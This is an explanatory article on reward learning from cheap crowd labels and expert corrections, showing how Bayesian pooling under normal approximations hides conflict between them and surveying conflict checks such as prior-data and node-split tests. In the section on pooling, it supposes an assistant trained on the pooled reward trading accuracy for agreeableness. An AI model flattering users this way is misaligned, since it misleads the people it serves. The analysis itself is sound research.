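# Detecting conflict between cheap and expert feedback before pooling reward evidence

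## Reward evidence from cheap and expert feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their behaviour. It represents what they want as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each of the system's possible actions, with higher numbers for better actions. Nobody can write this rule by hand for a task like "answer questions well", so engineers estimate it from human feedback and train the system to score highly on the estimate. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices.

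Cheap feedback consists of low-cost labels, such as clicks, comparisons by crowd workers and judgments by another AI. Expert feedback is more careful evidence, such as a skilled demonstration, a correction to a faulty answer or a specialist's review, though experts can be wrong too. A project usually has far more cheap feedback than expert feedback.

One natural way to use both cheap and expert feedback is to treat every label as evidence about a single underlying reward and combine the labels using probability theory. This works well when the two kinds of evidence roughly agree. When they don't, the result is still a single estimate with an error bar as narrow as if they had agreed, so the error bar doesn't reveal the conflict. Explaining why requires some background on how a click or an edit becomes evidence about the reward.

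### From a choice to a likelihood

The usual account comes from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), which treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, where the person tends to pick options with high reward. The analyst has to specify the options and map each one to something the system could do, because the reward function only scores the system's behaviour. For example, a person who can switch off a robot has two options, pressing the button or doing nothing. Pressing maps to the robot standing still from that moment on, and doing nothing maps to the robot finishing what it had started. A press is therefore evidence that standing still had the higher reward.

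The phrase "tends to" has a precise form. If r is the reward function, the probability that the person picks option c is

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set)

This is the noisy-rational choice model, also known as the Boltzmann model. Its rationality coefficient, β, sets how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the person always takes the best option (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*). Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that people settle for "good enough". Among all patterns of choice that fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average, the exponential one is the most random, so it adds the fewest further assumptions. The model is still used, for example in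 *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and shutdowns.

For a comparison the set holds just the two items on the screen, A and B, and the formula shrinks to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies most reward models in RLHF. The choice probabilities depend only on the gap between the two rewards, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change them. With β = 1, people pick the better item 73% of the time when the gap is one unit and 88% of the time when it is two.

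A demonstration is a choice from a much larger set, which contains everything the person could have done instead. The same formula applies, but with an enormous sum in the denominator. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026), a method for learning from several feedback types at once, breaks up the sum by treating a demonstration as a sequence of single-action choices, each scored by its long-run value. Demonstrations are informative because the set is so large. Jeon and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room with a rug in it. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal can show that the rug is bad, but shows nothing about the goal. A demonstration is evidence about both, because the alternatives include paths that never reach the goal. However, nobody observes the set of alternatives, so the analyst has to guess it, and a wrong guess leads to a wrong inference even when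 the expert behaved well.

Corrections fall in between. When someone pushes a robot arm mid-movement, they choose among all the pushes they could have made, and each push translates into a smoothly bent version of the original path. A simpler reading treats the correction as a preference for the corrected version over the original, which is how *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines corrections. This reading carries over easily to text, since a specialist who edits a draft has in effect preferred the edited version to the original.

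### From a likelihood to a reward posterior

The choice model runs from rewards to choices. Learning needs the other direction, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r) · P(r)

On the right, P(r) is the prior, the probability of each reward function before any feedback arrives. The left side is the reward posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions after accounting for the feedback. Its width shows how much uncertainty remains, given the model.

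Standard RLHF doesn't compute this distribution. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe, which fits a Bradley-Terry model by maximum likelihood and so keeps only the best-fitting reward. In simple cases, an error bar is still available. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that if the reward is a weighted sum of features, fitting Bradley-Terry amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two items' features. With enough data, the estimated weights then follow an approximately normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher information. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses the same result to choose which comparisons to collect. A large set of feedback can therefore be summarized by an estimate and a standard error.

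For one comparison with β = 1 and a single unknown weight, the Fisher information is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in the feature, where p is the probability of the choice. p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when both options are equally likely. A general β multiplies the information by β², so each label gives at most β²/4 of information about a reward gap. Xing (2026) derives this ceiling for raters with limited attention in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. The assumed β therefore directly affects the error bar. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a higher assumed β makes the posterior more concentrated, and they note that researchers often set β to 1, or to one fixed value for every type of feedback.

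### Pooling

Pooling means combining sources into one reward posterior by multiplying their likelihoods:

P(r | all feedback) ∝ P(r) · P(cheap feedback | r) · P(expert feedback | r)

Jeon and colleagues give this product for any mixture of feedback types, optionally with a separate β for each piece of feedback. It assumes conditional independence, meaning that once the reward is known, one label gives no further information about another. This assumption fails when many crowd workers share a bias toward the same kind of answer.

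Pooling is attractive because nobody has to decide how much a demonstration should count against a comparison. Baur and colleagues give the example of one demonstration and 25 comparisons, where any hand-picked weighting would be arbitrary. In their method, the data and the feedback models determine the weighting. They also have decent evidence that pooling tolerates bad data. In two small grid worlds, with 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stop signals and a single demonstration, they made the simulated comparisons noisier than the model assumed, and the pooled method kept about 90% of its performance. When they corrupted the demonstration, it kept only 38% to 50%.

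That result is encouraging, but it covers only labels that are more random than stated, not labels that lean consistently in one direction. Baur and colleagues used only simulated feedback and leave the systematic biases of real people to future work. The difference between random and consistently biased labels matters a great deal, as the following example shows.

### An assistant that may or may not flatter

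Suppose the reward for an assistant's reply is

r(reply) = accuracy + θ · agreeableness

Accuracy has weight 1, which fixes the scale, and the weight θ on agreeableness is unknown. If θ is positive, people value agreeableness in addition to accuracy. If it is negative, they count agreeableness against a reply, perhaps because it comes across as flattery. The numbers that follow are invented, and β = 1 for everyone.

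The cheap feedback consists of 10,000 crowd comparisons. Each one compares two equally accurate replies, one of which is one unit more agreeable. The crowd picks the more agreeable reply 57.4% of the time, which corresponds to θ = +0.3 under the Bradley-Terry model. Each comparison contributes Fisher information of 0.574 × 0.426, or slightly under 0.25, so all 10,000 contribute roughly 2,500. The standard error is one over the square root of that total, or 0.02.

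The expert feedback consists of forty corrections by specialists. Each correction changes agreeableness by about 1.3 units without changing accuracy. About two-thirds of the corrections lower agreeableness, which gives θ = −0.5. Because the changes are larger, each correction provides about 0.4 units of information, so all forty provide 16, for a standard error of 0.25.

### Conflict is different from noise

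The crowd preferred the less agreeable reply in 43 out of 100 comparisons. This disagreement is random noise within one source. It does no harm because the choice model includes it, the standard error accounts for it, and collecting more labels averages it out.

Two sources conflict when their estimates of the reward differ by more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Here the estimates differ by 0.8. If the crowd and the specialists were measuring the same θ with the errors they report, the difference between their estimates would have a standard error of √(0.25² + 0.02²), or about 0.25. A difference more than three times that size is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two sources are converging on different values, collecting more labels of the same kinds won't close the gap.

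Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. A method that learns from her words will infer with high confidence that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her actions will infer with high confidence that she prefers cake. She may talk about toast to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better and keep giving in. It is unclear which explanation is right, but at least one of the methods is confidently wrong. This means that at least one source is misspecified, so the assumed model of how its feedback arises doesn't match how it really arises.

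A careful analyst can sometimes find the problem from the cheap labels alone. Xing describes one such test, based on cycles. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero, since each is a difference of rewards. Xing ran the test on 15,001 human votes between chatbots from the public site Chatbot Arena. The part of the voting pattern that no single score could explain made up 4.2% of the total, against 2.5% expected from sampling noise alone. Chance would produce an excess that large less than 1% of the time.

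A shared leaning passes that same check, however. Suppose every rater adds a bonus b to a reply for some property such as a familiar format, regardless of its merits. The bonuses cancel around a cycle exactly as the rewards do. Xing proves that the Bradley-Terry model then fits perfectly, and that the reward it recovers is the true reward (times β) plus the bonus. In the running example, a true θ of −0.5 and a crowd that overrates agreeableness by 0.8 per unit would generate precisely the observed +0.3. Ten million more such comparisons would fit just as well and shrink the error bar around the same wrong number. Detecting a leaning of this kind takes evidence from outside the source, and here the forty corrections are the only such evidence available. (They might be what's off, of course. The gap by itself doesn't settle who is right.)

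### What pooling does to the gap

Now pool the two sources with a flat prior, one that treats every value of θ as equally likely beforehand. With normal approximations, multiplying likelihoods comes down to a weighted average. The weights are the precisions, where precision means one over the squared standard error: 16 for the specialists and 2,500 for the crowd. (This is ordinary statistics, and researchers who combine the results of several experiments use the same formula under the name of fixed-effect estimation.)

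pooled θ = (16 × (−0.5) + 2,500 × 0.3) / (16 + 2,500) = 742 / 2,516 = 0.295

standard error = 1 / √2,516 = 0.020

Adding the specialists' corrections moved the pooled estimate only from 0.300 to 0.295. Their share of the total weight is 0.6%, and they would need about 6,250 corrections to match the crowd's weight. Their evidence alone put about 98% probability on a negative θ, but the pooled posterior puts almost none there. An assistant trained on the pooled reward would gain reward by giving up a quarter of a unit of accuracy for one more unit of agreeableness, a trade that would reduce the reward under the specialists' estimate.

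Being outvoted is perhaps what forty people should expect. The more serious trouble is the 0.020. The standard error formula contains the two precisions and nothing else. The estimates themselves, −0.5 and +0.3, don't appear in it, so the distance between them can't affect it. Changing what the specialists found, while keeping their precision at 16, makes this plain:

| Expert estimate of θ | Gap from the crowd's +0.3 | Pooled estimate | Pooled standard error |
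|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.020 |
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.295 | 0.020 |
| −5.0 | 5.3 | 0.266 | 0.020 |

In the last row, the experts rate agreeableness as extremely bad, but the pooled estimate for it is still mildly positive, with the same confidence as if everyone had agreed.

The algebra shows where the information goes. Write a and b for the two estimates, v and w for their precisions, and m for the pooled estimate. The product of the two bell curves is then

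exp(−½ (v + w)(θ − m)²) × exp(−½ · (vw / (v + w)) · (a − b)²)

The first factor is the pooled posterior. The second depends on the gap between the sources but not on θ. It equals about 0.006 in the example, and would equal 1 if the estimates had coincided. The last step of Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to sum to one, which cancels any factor that doesn't involve θ, so the final posterior doesn't show the conflict.

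This cancellation is exact only under the normal approximation. In the full Bradley-Terry likelihood, the information per comparison varies a little with θ (0.244 at +0.3 and 0.235 at −0.5), but for these numbers that would change the error bar by less than a thousandth. Replacing the normal distribution with another bell-shaped one would change the result more. In *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, a review of fifty years of work in Bayesian statistics, O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012) point out that when sources conflict, models built on normal distributions typically place the posterior between them, even where this compromise contradicts both. They discuss statistical models in general, but the point also applies to reward learning wherever the normal approximation holds. With precisions of 16 and 2,500, the compromise is very close to the crowd's estimate.

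Baur and colleagues suggest that the uncertainty in a learned reward can help to judge how consistent the feedback types are. Their plots show the reward and its uncertainty for each feedback type separately, next to the combined result, so a reader can compare them. The width of the combined posterior alone, at least in the normal case, can't show whether the feedback types are consistent.

An analyst therefore has to look for conflict before pooling the crowd's evidence with the specialists'. Three families of checks do this. Prior-data conflict checks measure how surprising the cheap labels would be if the expert evidence were right. Posterior predictive checks compare the expert data with data simulated from a fitted model. Held-out expert agreement tests score the cheap labels, or a reward model trained on them, against expert judgments not used in the fitting.

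## How far crowd and expert judgments differ when measured

The gap of 0.8 in the running example is invented. Measuring a real gap requires a dataset in which both groups judged the same items and the publisher kept each person's label, and such datasets are scarce. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined four collections of human judgments and could use only two. One of the others had a single participant per conversation, so no two people rated the same item. The other contained only combined scores, with no record of who gave them.

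The first usable collection, MultiPref, contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. The second, MT-Bench, has no ordinary crowd workers and instead compares the judgments of the benchmark's own authors with those of experts they recruited.

Each group had two people, so it had a majority only when both agreed. The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. Jha's main analysis therefore keeps only items on which each group was unanimous.

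| Dataset | Groups compared | Unanimous items | Majority label differs | Winner reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Crowd and experts | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% |
| MT-Bench | Benchmark authors and experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% |

The crowd and expert majority labels differ if, for instance, the crowd picks answer A and the experts call a tie. The winner reverses only if the groups pick opposite answers. In MultiPref, that happened on about one item in eleven, even though each group was unanimous.

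Jha treats 9.2% as a floor, since unanimous items are probably easier. Across all of MultiPref, the reversal rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on how the analyst handles split pairs of raters. The low figure comes from counting every split pair as a tie, which divides the same 265 or so reversals by all 10,461 items, so it isn't really a rival to the 9.2% estimate. The high figure comes from a rule that assigns a winner to nearly every split pair, so some of its reversals reflect only indecision. When Jha divided the comparisons into thirds by the gap in quality between the two models, the share with differing majorities was about the same in each third, so the disagreements aren't concentrated on close calls.

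### Identical rankings

In each dataset, ranking the six models by either group's labels gives the same order. But Jha shows that how much the choice of annotators matters depends on how many models are being ranked.

Switching from expert to crowd judgments moved each MultiPref model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Two neighbouring models swap ranks if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them, and that difference has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Six models spread evenly over the observed range are 4 points apart, so each neighbouring pair has about a 6% chance of swapping, and the chance of at least one swap is 28%. Ten models in the same range are 2.2 points apart, which raises the chance of at least one swap to 86%. With twenty models, it is above 99.9%.

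The direction of that argument is more reliable than its percentages, because packing more models into the same range does shrink the gaps between them. Jha supports the 28% figure by resampling the real items, which displaced a model in 28% of trials. But the real models aren't evenly spaced. One pair is 0.8 points apart, and on Jha's figures that pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Putting all five real gaps into the same formula gives roughly 60%, so the match between the two 28% figures is weak support.

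A stable ranking gives little reassurance for reward learning, because a reward model trains on individual comparisons, not on the win rates in which the reversals cancel out. A ranking can also hide a consistent bias. If the crowd overrated agreeableness but all six models were equally agreeable, the win rates would not change. Jha expects reward models to inherit the item-level disagreement but didn't train any to test this.

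### Ratings of empathy

Jha's figures show how often the groups differ but give little evidence on whether they differ in a consistent direction. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) give better evidence on direction in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, a study of 200 supportive text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another responds. Three communication specialists, who also co-wrote the study, rated the conversations on 21 scales, such as how far the reply validated the person's emotions. The crowd ratings came mostly from the original datasets, with one to eleven workers per conversation.

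Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The median kappa across the scales was 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.33 between the crowd's average rating and the experts' median rating.

The crowd also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 scales. Three of the scales measure faults, such as dismissing the person's feelings, so at least 15 of the 18 higher ratings were more favorable. If higher and lower ratings were equally likely on each scale, 18 or more of the 21 would be higher less than once in a thousand times, though many of the scales overlap heavily, so the real odds are less extreme. In one dataset, at least one crowd worker saw validation or understanding in 48% of the conversations that the experts judged dismissive, a disagreement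 that never occurred between two experts.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers give credit for good intentions, while experts score the text itself. The usual remedies didn't close the gap. Workers in one dataset had up to an hour of training, but their ratings were still less reliable than the experts'. Averaging several workers' ratings didn't bring the crowd up to the experts' level of agreement either.

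### Scattered and directional disagreement

Averaging fails here for a reason that a short formula makes clear. Suppose n crowd labels bear on some quantity, and each differs from the experts' value by a shared lean b plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. Then

expected squared distance between the crowd's average and the experts' value = b² + σ²/n

Collecting more labels shrinks the error from scattered disagreement (σ²/n) toward zero but leaves the error from directional disagreement (b²) unchanged. In the running example, the crowd's estimate leans 0.8 away from the specialists'. With 100 crowd comparisons, the crowd's standard error is about 0.2, so the lean is about four standard errors. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to about 0.02 and the lean is about forty standard errors, although the crowd's estimate is no closer to the specialists'.

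Scattered errors still shrink the estimated reward gap towards zero, though they don't change its sign. If a fifth of the crowd's answers were random clicks, a true gap of 0.50 would be estimated as about 0.40 unless the analyst lowered β to account for them.

A hate-speech study comes close to the purely scattered case. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, then asked one expert to relabel 120 of them blind. Individual workers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa 0.47), but the expert matched the crowd's majority on 88.3% of the comments, and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous. Most of the workers' errors evidently cancelled, though 14 disagreements with a single expert are too few to rule out a small lean. *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately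 Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025) describes a similar pattern, in which crowd workers agreed poorly with each other but their majority vote came closer to the experts.

Literary writing is the opposite case. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, collected 150 pairs of short excerpts imitating well-known authors. In each pair, a graduate-trained writer wrote one excerpt and a prompted language model wrote the other. Three trained writers and 19 general readers compared the quality of the excerpts without knowing which was which. The reported odds ratios imply that the trained writers chose the AI text about 27% of the time and the general readers about 57%.

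The pooling calculation can be repeated on real data using these results, with "written by AI" as the single unknown feature and β = 1 for everyone. The estimated weight of that feature is −1.02 from the trained writers' judgments, with a standard error of about 0.20, and +0.30 from the general readers' judgments, with a standard error of about 0.04. (The invented crowd also had a weight of +0.30, but this is a coincidence.) The two estimates are more than six standard errors apart. Pooling them gives +0.24 with a standard error of 0.04, so a reward learned from both groups would, with high confidence, favour the AI-written text, which the trained writers rejected nearly three times out of four.

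The general readers barely agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.08. Averaging many such labels reduces random error, but it doesn't remove even a small bias that the raters share, and low agreement doesn't rule out such a bias.

The conflict also depended on which system wrote the text. When Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, both groups came to prefer the AI version, at 58% for trained writers and 70% for general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a majority-vote analysis in which the gap between the groups fell from 38.7 percentage points before fine-tuning to 6.7 after, possibly because fine-tuning removed the clichés the experts had been spotting. A measurement on one model's output may therefore not apply to its successor's.

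### Code and medicine

Crowd and expert judgments of programs differ little. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), a platform where people compare AI-written programs, two experienced programmers re-judged 470 sessions. They agreed with the original votes 80.4% and 86.0% of the time, and with each other 83.2% of the time. The experts therefore agreed with the original voters about as often as they agreed with each other. This may be because everyone could run the code and see what it did.

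Medical answers are harder for a layperson to check. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, showed five physicians and ten laypeople the same 90 chatbot answers to patients' questions. The physicians' ratings differed clearly among the three chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The study was small, and the two groups judged different qualities, such as accuracy for the physicians and trustworthiness for the laypeople.

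If the pattern holds, it reveals a less obvious kind of directional disagreement. A crowd that can't see a difference between two answers will split its comparisons near 50–50. With β fixed at 1, thousands of these comparisons count as strong evidence that the answers are equally good, and they can outweigh the judgments of the few physicians who could tell them apart.

### AI judges

AI judgments are now the cheapest labels, so it matters which group they resemble. Jha had three open-weight models, two from Qwen and one from Google, judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref items with the answers shown in both orders. When a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The gaps for the three models were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. Over all the items, the gap is smaller, between 2.2 and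 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the confidence interval reaches zero.

The cause of the judges' lean towards the crowd is unknown. Jha first attributed it to noise in the labels, but dropped that explanation because it predicts the largest lean in the most consistent judge. The largest lean was in the least consistent judge, which changed its verdict on 44.6% of items when the answers swapped places. Jha now suggests that the lean arises because developers tune these models on preferences bought from crowd workers, but nobody outside the developers can test this without records of the tuning data.

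*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that found a larger lean towards lay judgments. GPT-4 compared answers to 25 questions in dietetics and 25 in mental health. It agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields, with dietitians 64% of the time and with psychologists 60%. Telling it to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points and lowered its agreement with lay users by the same amount.

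Other results, however, show AI models agreeing with experts more than crowd workers do. In the empathy study, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a median kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with the crowd's 0.33. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that when AI models and 165 crowd workers labelled texts using the same written codebook, the AI labels agreed more closely with the human coders' labels than the crowd's did. In both studies, the researchers spelled out the experts' standard, and Kumar and colleagues added three examples with expert scores. This could explain the difference, since a judge asked only which answer is better has to supply its own standard. However, the closest thing to a direct test here is the expert persona, which had a small effect.

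Combining several AI judges may not bring their rankings closer to those of experts. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers from four medical AI systems, then gave the same pairs to three frontier models. The models mostly agreed with the physicians on the best system but not on the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones, their average correlations with the physicians were 0.47, 0.27 and −0.20, and combining all three gave −0.07. These numbers are coarse because there were only four systems to rank. OpenEvidence, whose product the physicians ranked first, supplied most of the questions and sent out the surveys, though the physicians didn't know which system had written which answer. The study had no lay raters, so it can't show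 whether the models' judgments leaned towards those of a crowd.

If AI judges and crowd workers share a bias, their labels violate the independence assumption behind pooling, and pooling them increases confidence in the shared error.

### Neither group is the true reward

None of these studies measures the reward itself, so the gaps they report, like the invented one, don't show whether the crowd or the experts are right. Formal agreement tests can't show this either. Experts disagreed with each other on half of MultiPref's items, which is reason enough not to treat their labels as ground truth.

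Crowd workers may sometimes judge better than experts. For six of the scales in the empathy study, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. The crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more closely than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that politeness may have inflated both sets of ratings. But if the reward is meant to capture whether someone felt understood, it is hard to justify overruling that person's own rating.

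The same doubt arises in image safety. Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, compared raters trained in safety policy with 637 people recruited across ages, genders and ethnic groups. The trained raters passed many images that the larger group found harmful, especially images involving bias or stereotypes. The researchers had picked contested images, favouring ones that most trained raters had passed and the original submitter had reported as unsafe, so the trained raters' miss rate is higher than it would be in a random sample. Even so, policy training may not teach raters to notice stereotypes that the people stereotyped recognise at once.

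The two groups may also disagree without either being mistaken. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models each reader's verdict on a story as a weighted sum of the text's features. The readers fall into two main types with different weights, and the type made up largely of lay readers puts more weight on readability and rich vocabulary. On this account, the two groups are reporting different reward functions, and a single pooled θ doesn't describe either one.

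## Prior-data conflict checks with expert evidence as the prior

Before pooling, an analyst can check for conflict by asking how surprising the crowd's labels would be if the specialists were right. Bayesian statisticians have long asked a similar question about priors, which summarise what people believed before seeing the data. In *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, Evans and Moshonov (2006) call it a prior-data conflict when most of the prior's probability lies on values that the data all but rule out.

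To use this idea for rewards, the analyst treats the posterior from the expert feedback as the prior and the cheap labels as the new data. Bayes' rule allows this because the posterior from one batch of evidence can serve as the prior for the next. However, the methods come from general statistics and were tried on problems such as influenza severity and HIV prevalence, so the results don't show how well the checks work on feedback from crowds and specialists.

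Statisticians usually trust the data and doubt the prior, but here the data are the suspect side. Evans and Moshonov point out that enough data can overcome a prior-data conflict. In the running example, that is the problem, because 10,000 crowd comparisons have already overwhelmed forty expert corrections. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, argue that a conflict is worth finding even when the data swamp the prior, since it may reveal a mistake in how people set up the model. Their argument is stronger when the swamped evidence is the more careful of the two.

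### Forecasting the crowd's choices

The expert evidence has to be turned into a forecast of the cheap labels. This forecast is the prior predictive distribution:

m(y) = ∫ P(y | θ) · P(θ | expert feedback) dθ

Here y is a possible set of cheap labels. The formula averages the probability of those labels over every value of θ, weighting each value by how plausible it is given the specialists' corrections. An analyst can also build the forecast by drawing a value of θ from the expert posterior, simulating 10,000 comparisons with that value, and repeating this many times.

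In the running example, the forecast for the crowd's estimate is centred on the specialists' estimate of −0.5. Its standard deviation, which combines the specialists' uncertainty with the crowd's sampling noise, is 0.251, the same as the standard error of the gap. In 95% of simulations, the crowd would pick the more agreeable reply between 27% and 50% of the time, but the real crowd picked it 57.4% of the time.

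The distance between forecast and result, in standard deviations, is

z = (0.3 − (−0.5)) / 0.251 = 3.19

If the forecast were right, the probability of a crowd estimate at least this far out, in either direction, would be 0.0014. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) uses the same formula in a software package that checks priors for clinical trials.

The factor that Bayes' rule cancelled during pooling equals exp(−z²/2), which is about 0.006 for this z. The check therefore recovers exactly the information that pooling discards.

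The result here would be the same with the crowd's evidence as the prior. The forecast of the specialists' estimate would be centred on +0.3 with the same standard deviation of 0.251, and z would again be 3.19. Treating the expert evidence as the prior therefore gives it no extra weight in the check.

The forecast also depends on the choice model for the crowd. Nott and colleagues recommend checking that model first, because if no value of θ fits the labels, a comparison with the prior means little. The cycle test on chatbot votes is one way to check it, though it can't detect a bias that the voters share.

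### Three measures of surprise

"Far from the forecast" has an obvious meaning for a single normal estimate, but for a general dataset the analyst has to define it, and statisticians have proposed several definitions. In each formula below, y is the actual set of labels and Y is a set simulated from the forecast.

George Box proposed in 1980 to measure surprise by the probability of the data themselves:

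p = Pr( m(Y) ≤ m(y) )

Box's formula gives the share of simulated datasets that are no more probable than the real one. *A limit result for the prior predictive applied to checking for prior-data conflict* (Evans and Jang, 2011) shows that it is not suitable for checking a prior. In the running example, suppose the analyst applies the formula to the full list of 10,000 choices in order. Far more lists have a nearly even split than a lopsided one, so each list with a nearly even split has a very low probability. The lists less probable than the real one are those where the crowd picks the more agreeable reply between about 43% and 57% of the time. The forecast gives this range a probability of about 0.2, so the p-value is 0.2 and the check misses the conflict.

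The order of the choices caused the trouble, although it carries no information about θ. Evans and Moshonov avoid this by first reducing the data to a minimal sufficient statistic, the shortest summary that keeps everything the data can tell about the parameter. For the crowd this is just the number of times it chose the more agreeable reply. If T is that summary and m_T is its forecast distribution, then

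p = Pr( m_T(T(Y)) ≤ m_T(T(y)) )

Under the normal approximation, this gives the 0.0014 above.

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*, instead measure how far the data move the analyst's beliefs. They use a family of distances between distributions, the best known of which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D(y) = ∫ P(θ | y, expert feedback) · log[ P(θ | y, expert feedback) / P(θ | expert feedback) ] dθ

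p = Pr( D(Y) ≥ D(y) )

Some movement from the prior is normal, since 10,000 comparisons should make the estimates more precise. In the running example, the divergence would average about 2.5 if the crowd behaved as the expert prior predicts. The actual divergence is 7.1, and a simulated crowd would produce a value at least that large with probability 0.0014.

When the distributions are normal, the Evans-Moshonov and divergence checks give the same p-value. As the squared distance between the crowd's estimate and the expert mean grows, the forecast density falls steadily and the divergence rises steadily. The divergence behaves this way because the data affect it only by moving the posterior's centre. Both checks therefore rank all possible crowd estimates in the same order, and a p-value depends only on that order. Nott and colleagues prove this agreement for every divergence in the family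 they study.

Outside the normal case, the two checks can disagree. With the exact count of crowd choices, they differ only slightly, with a p-value of about 0.0012 for the Evans-Moshonov check and 0.0013 for the divergence check. Nott and colleagues give an example with a larger difference, using a uniform prior on a probability. Suppose the experts knew nothing about how often people would choose the more agreeable reply, and so gave every rate from 0% to 100% the same weight. Every count is then equally probable, and the Evans-Moshonov p-value is 1 whatever the crowd does. But the divergence check gives a p-value of about 0.04 if the crowd picks the more agreeable reply 98% of the time, because with plenty of data it compares the prior with the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Nott and colleagues admit that finding a conflict with a uniform prior seems strange.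 An analyst with very vague expert evidence should probably not rely on the divergence check alone.

Reporting several diagnostics doesn't add evidence. Penn's package prints five, including the p-value and a measure of how much the two distributions overlap, and Penn notes that all five depend on the same distance and spreads. The overlap measure is also easy to misread. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical distributions, and in the running example it is 0.03. But even if both estimates were −0.5, it would be only 0.40, because the crowd's distribution is much narrower than the experts'. The p-values avoid this problem because the forecast accounts for the difference in width.

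### Estimating θ twice

The node-split is a more flexible approach that estimates θ separately from each set of evidence and compares the results. *Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 2007) introduced the underlying test to find unusual units, such as a hospital that differs from the others. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) extended it to any quantity in a model that combines several sources.

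The analyst makes two copies of θ, one informed only by the expert feedback and one only by the crowd. Each copy gets a prior chosen to have little influence on the result, so that its posterior reflects only its own source. The analyst then draws a value from each posterior, takes the difference δ, and repeats this thousands of times. The conflict p-value is

c = 2 × min( Pr(δ > 0), Pr(δ ≤ 0) )

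If the two posteriors agree, δ falls on either side of zero about equally often and c is near 1. In the running example, only about 14 of 20,000 draws would have the experts' θ above the crowd's, which gives c = 0.0014 again. Presanis and colleagues remark that the name "conflict p-value" is a little misleading, because a small value means a large conflict.

The node-split is practical for reward learning. It needs only draws from two posteriors, so it works when the forecast has no formula, and the analyst doesn't have to call either source the prior. It is more complicated when the two sources share another unknown quantity. The analyst can then split that quantity too, or cut the flow of information so that only one source informs it.

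Presanis and colleagues tested the node-split on twelve data sources about HIV among women attending prenatal clinics. Two sources, both about women who injected drugs, conflicted with the rest. They had 882 and 473 participants, while some of the others had more than 100,000. This resembles a small set of corrections that conflicts with a large amount of crowd feedback, though the test couldn't show whether the small studies or the rest of the model were wrong.

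Their influenza example shows that checking a pooled model's fit is not enough to detect conflict. The sources conflicted in the younger age groups, yet the pooled model fitted each dataset adequately because its estimate of the proportion of infections that cause symptoms was implausibly low. A pooled reward model could hide a conflict in the same way if another parameter, such as one source's rationality coefficient, can adjust to absorb it.

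*Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence* (Plummer, 2025) proposes another diagnostic for prior-data conflict. It is simple to calculate from posterior draws and may also be used to compare different parts of a dataset.

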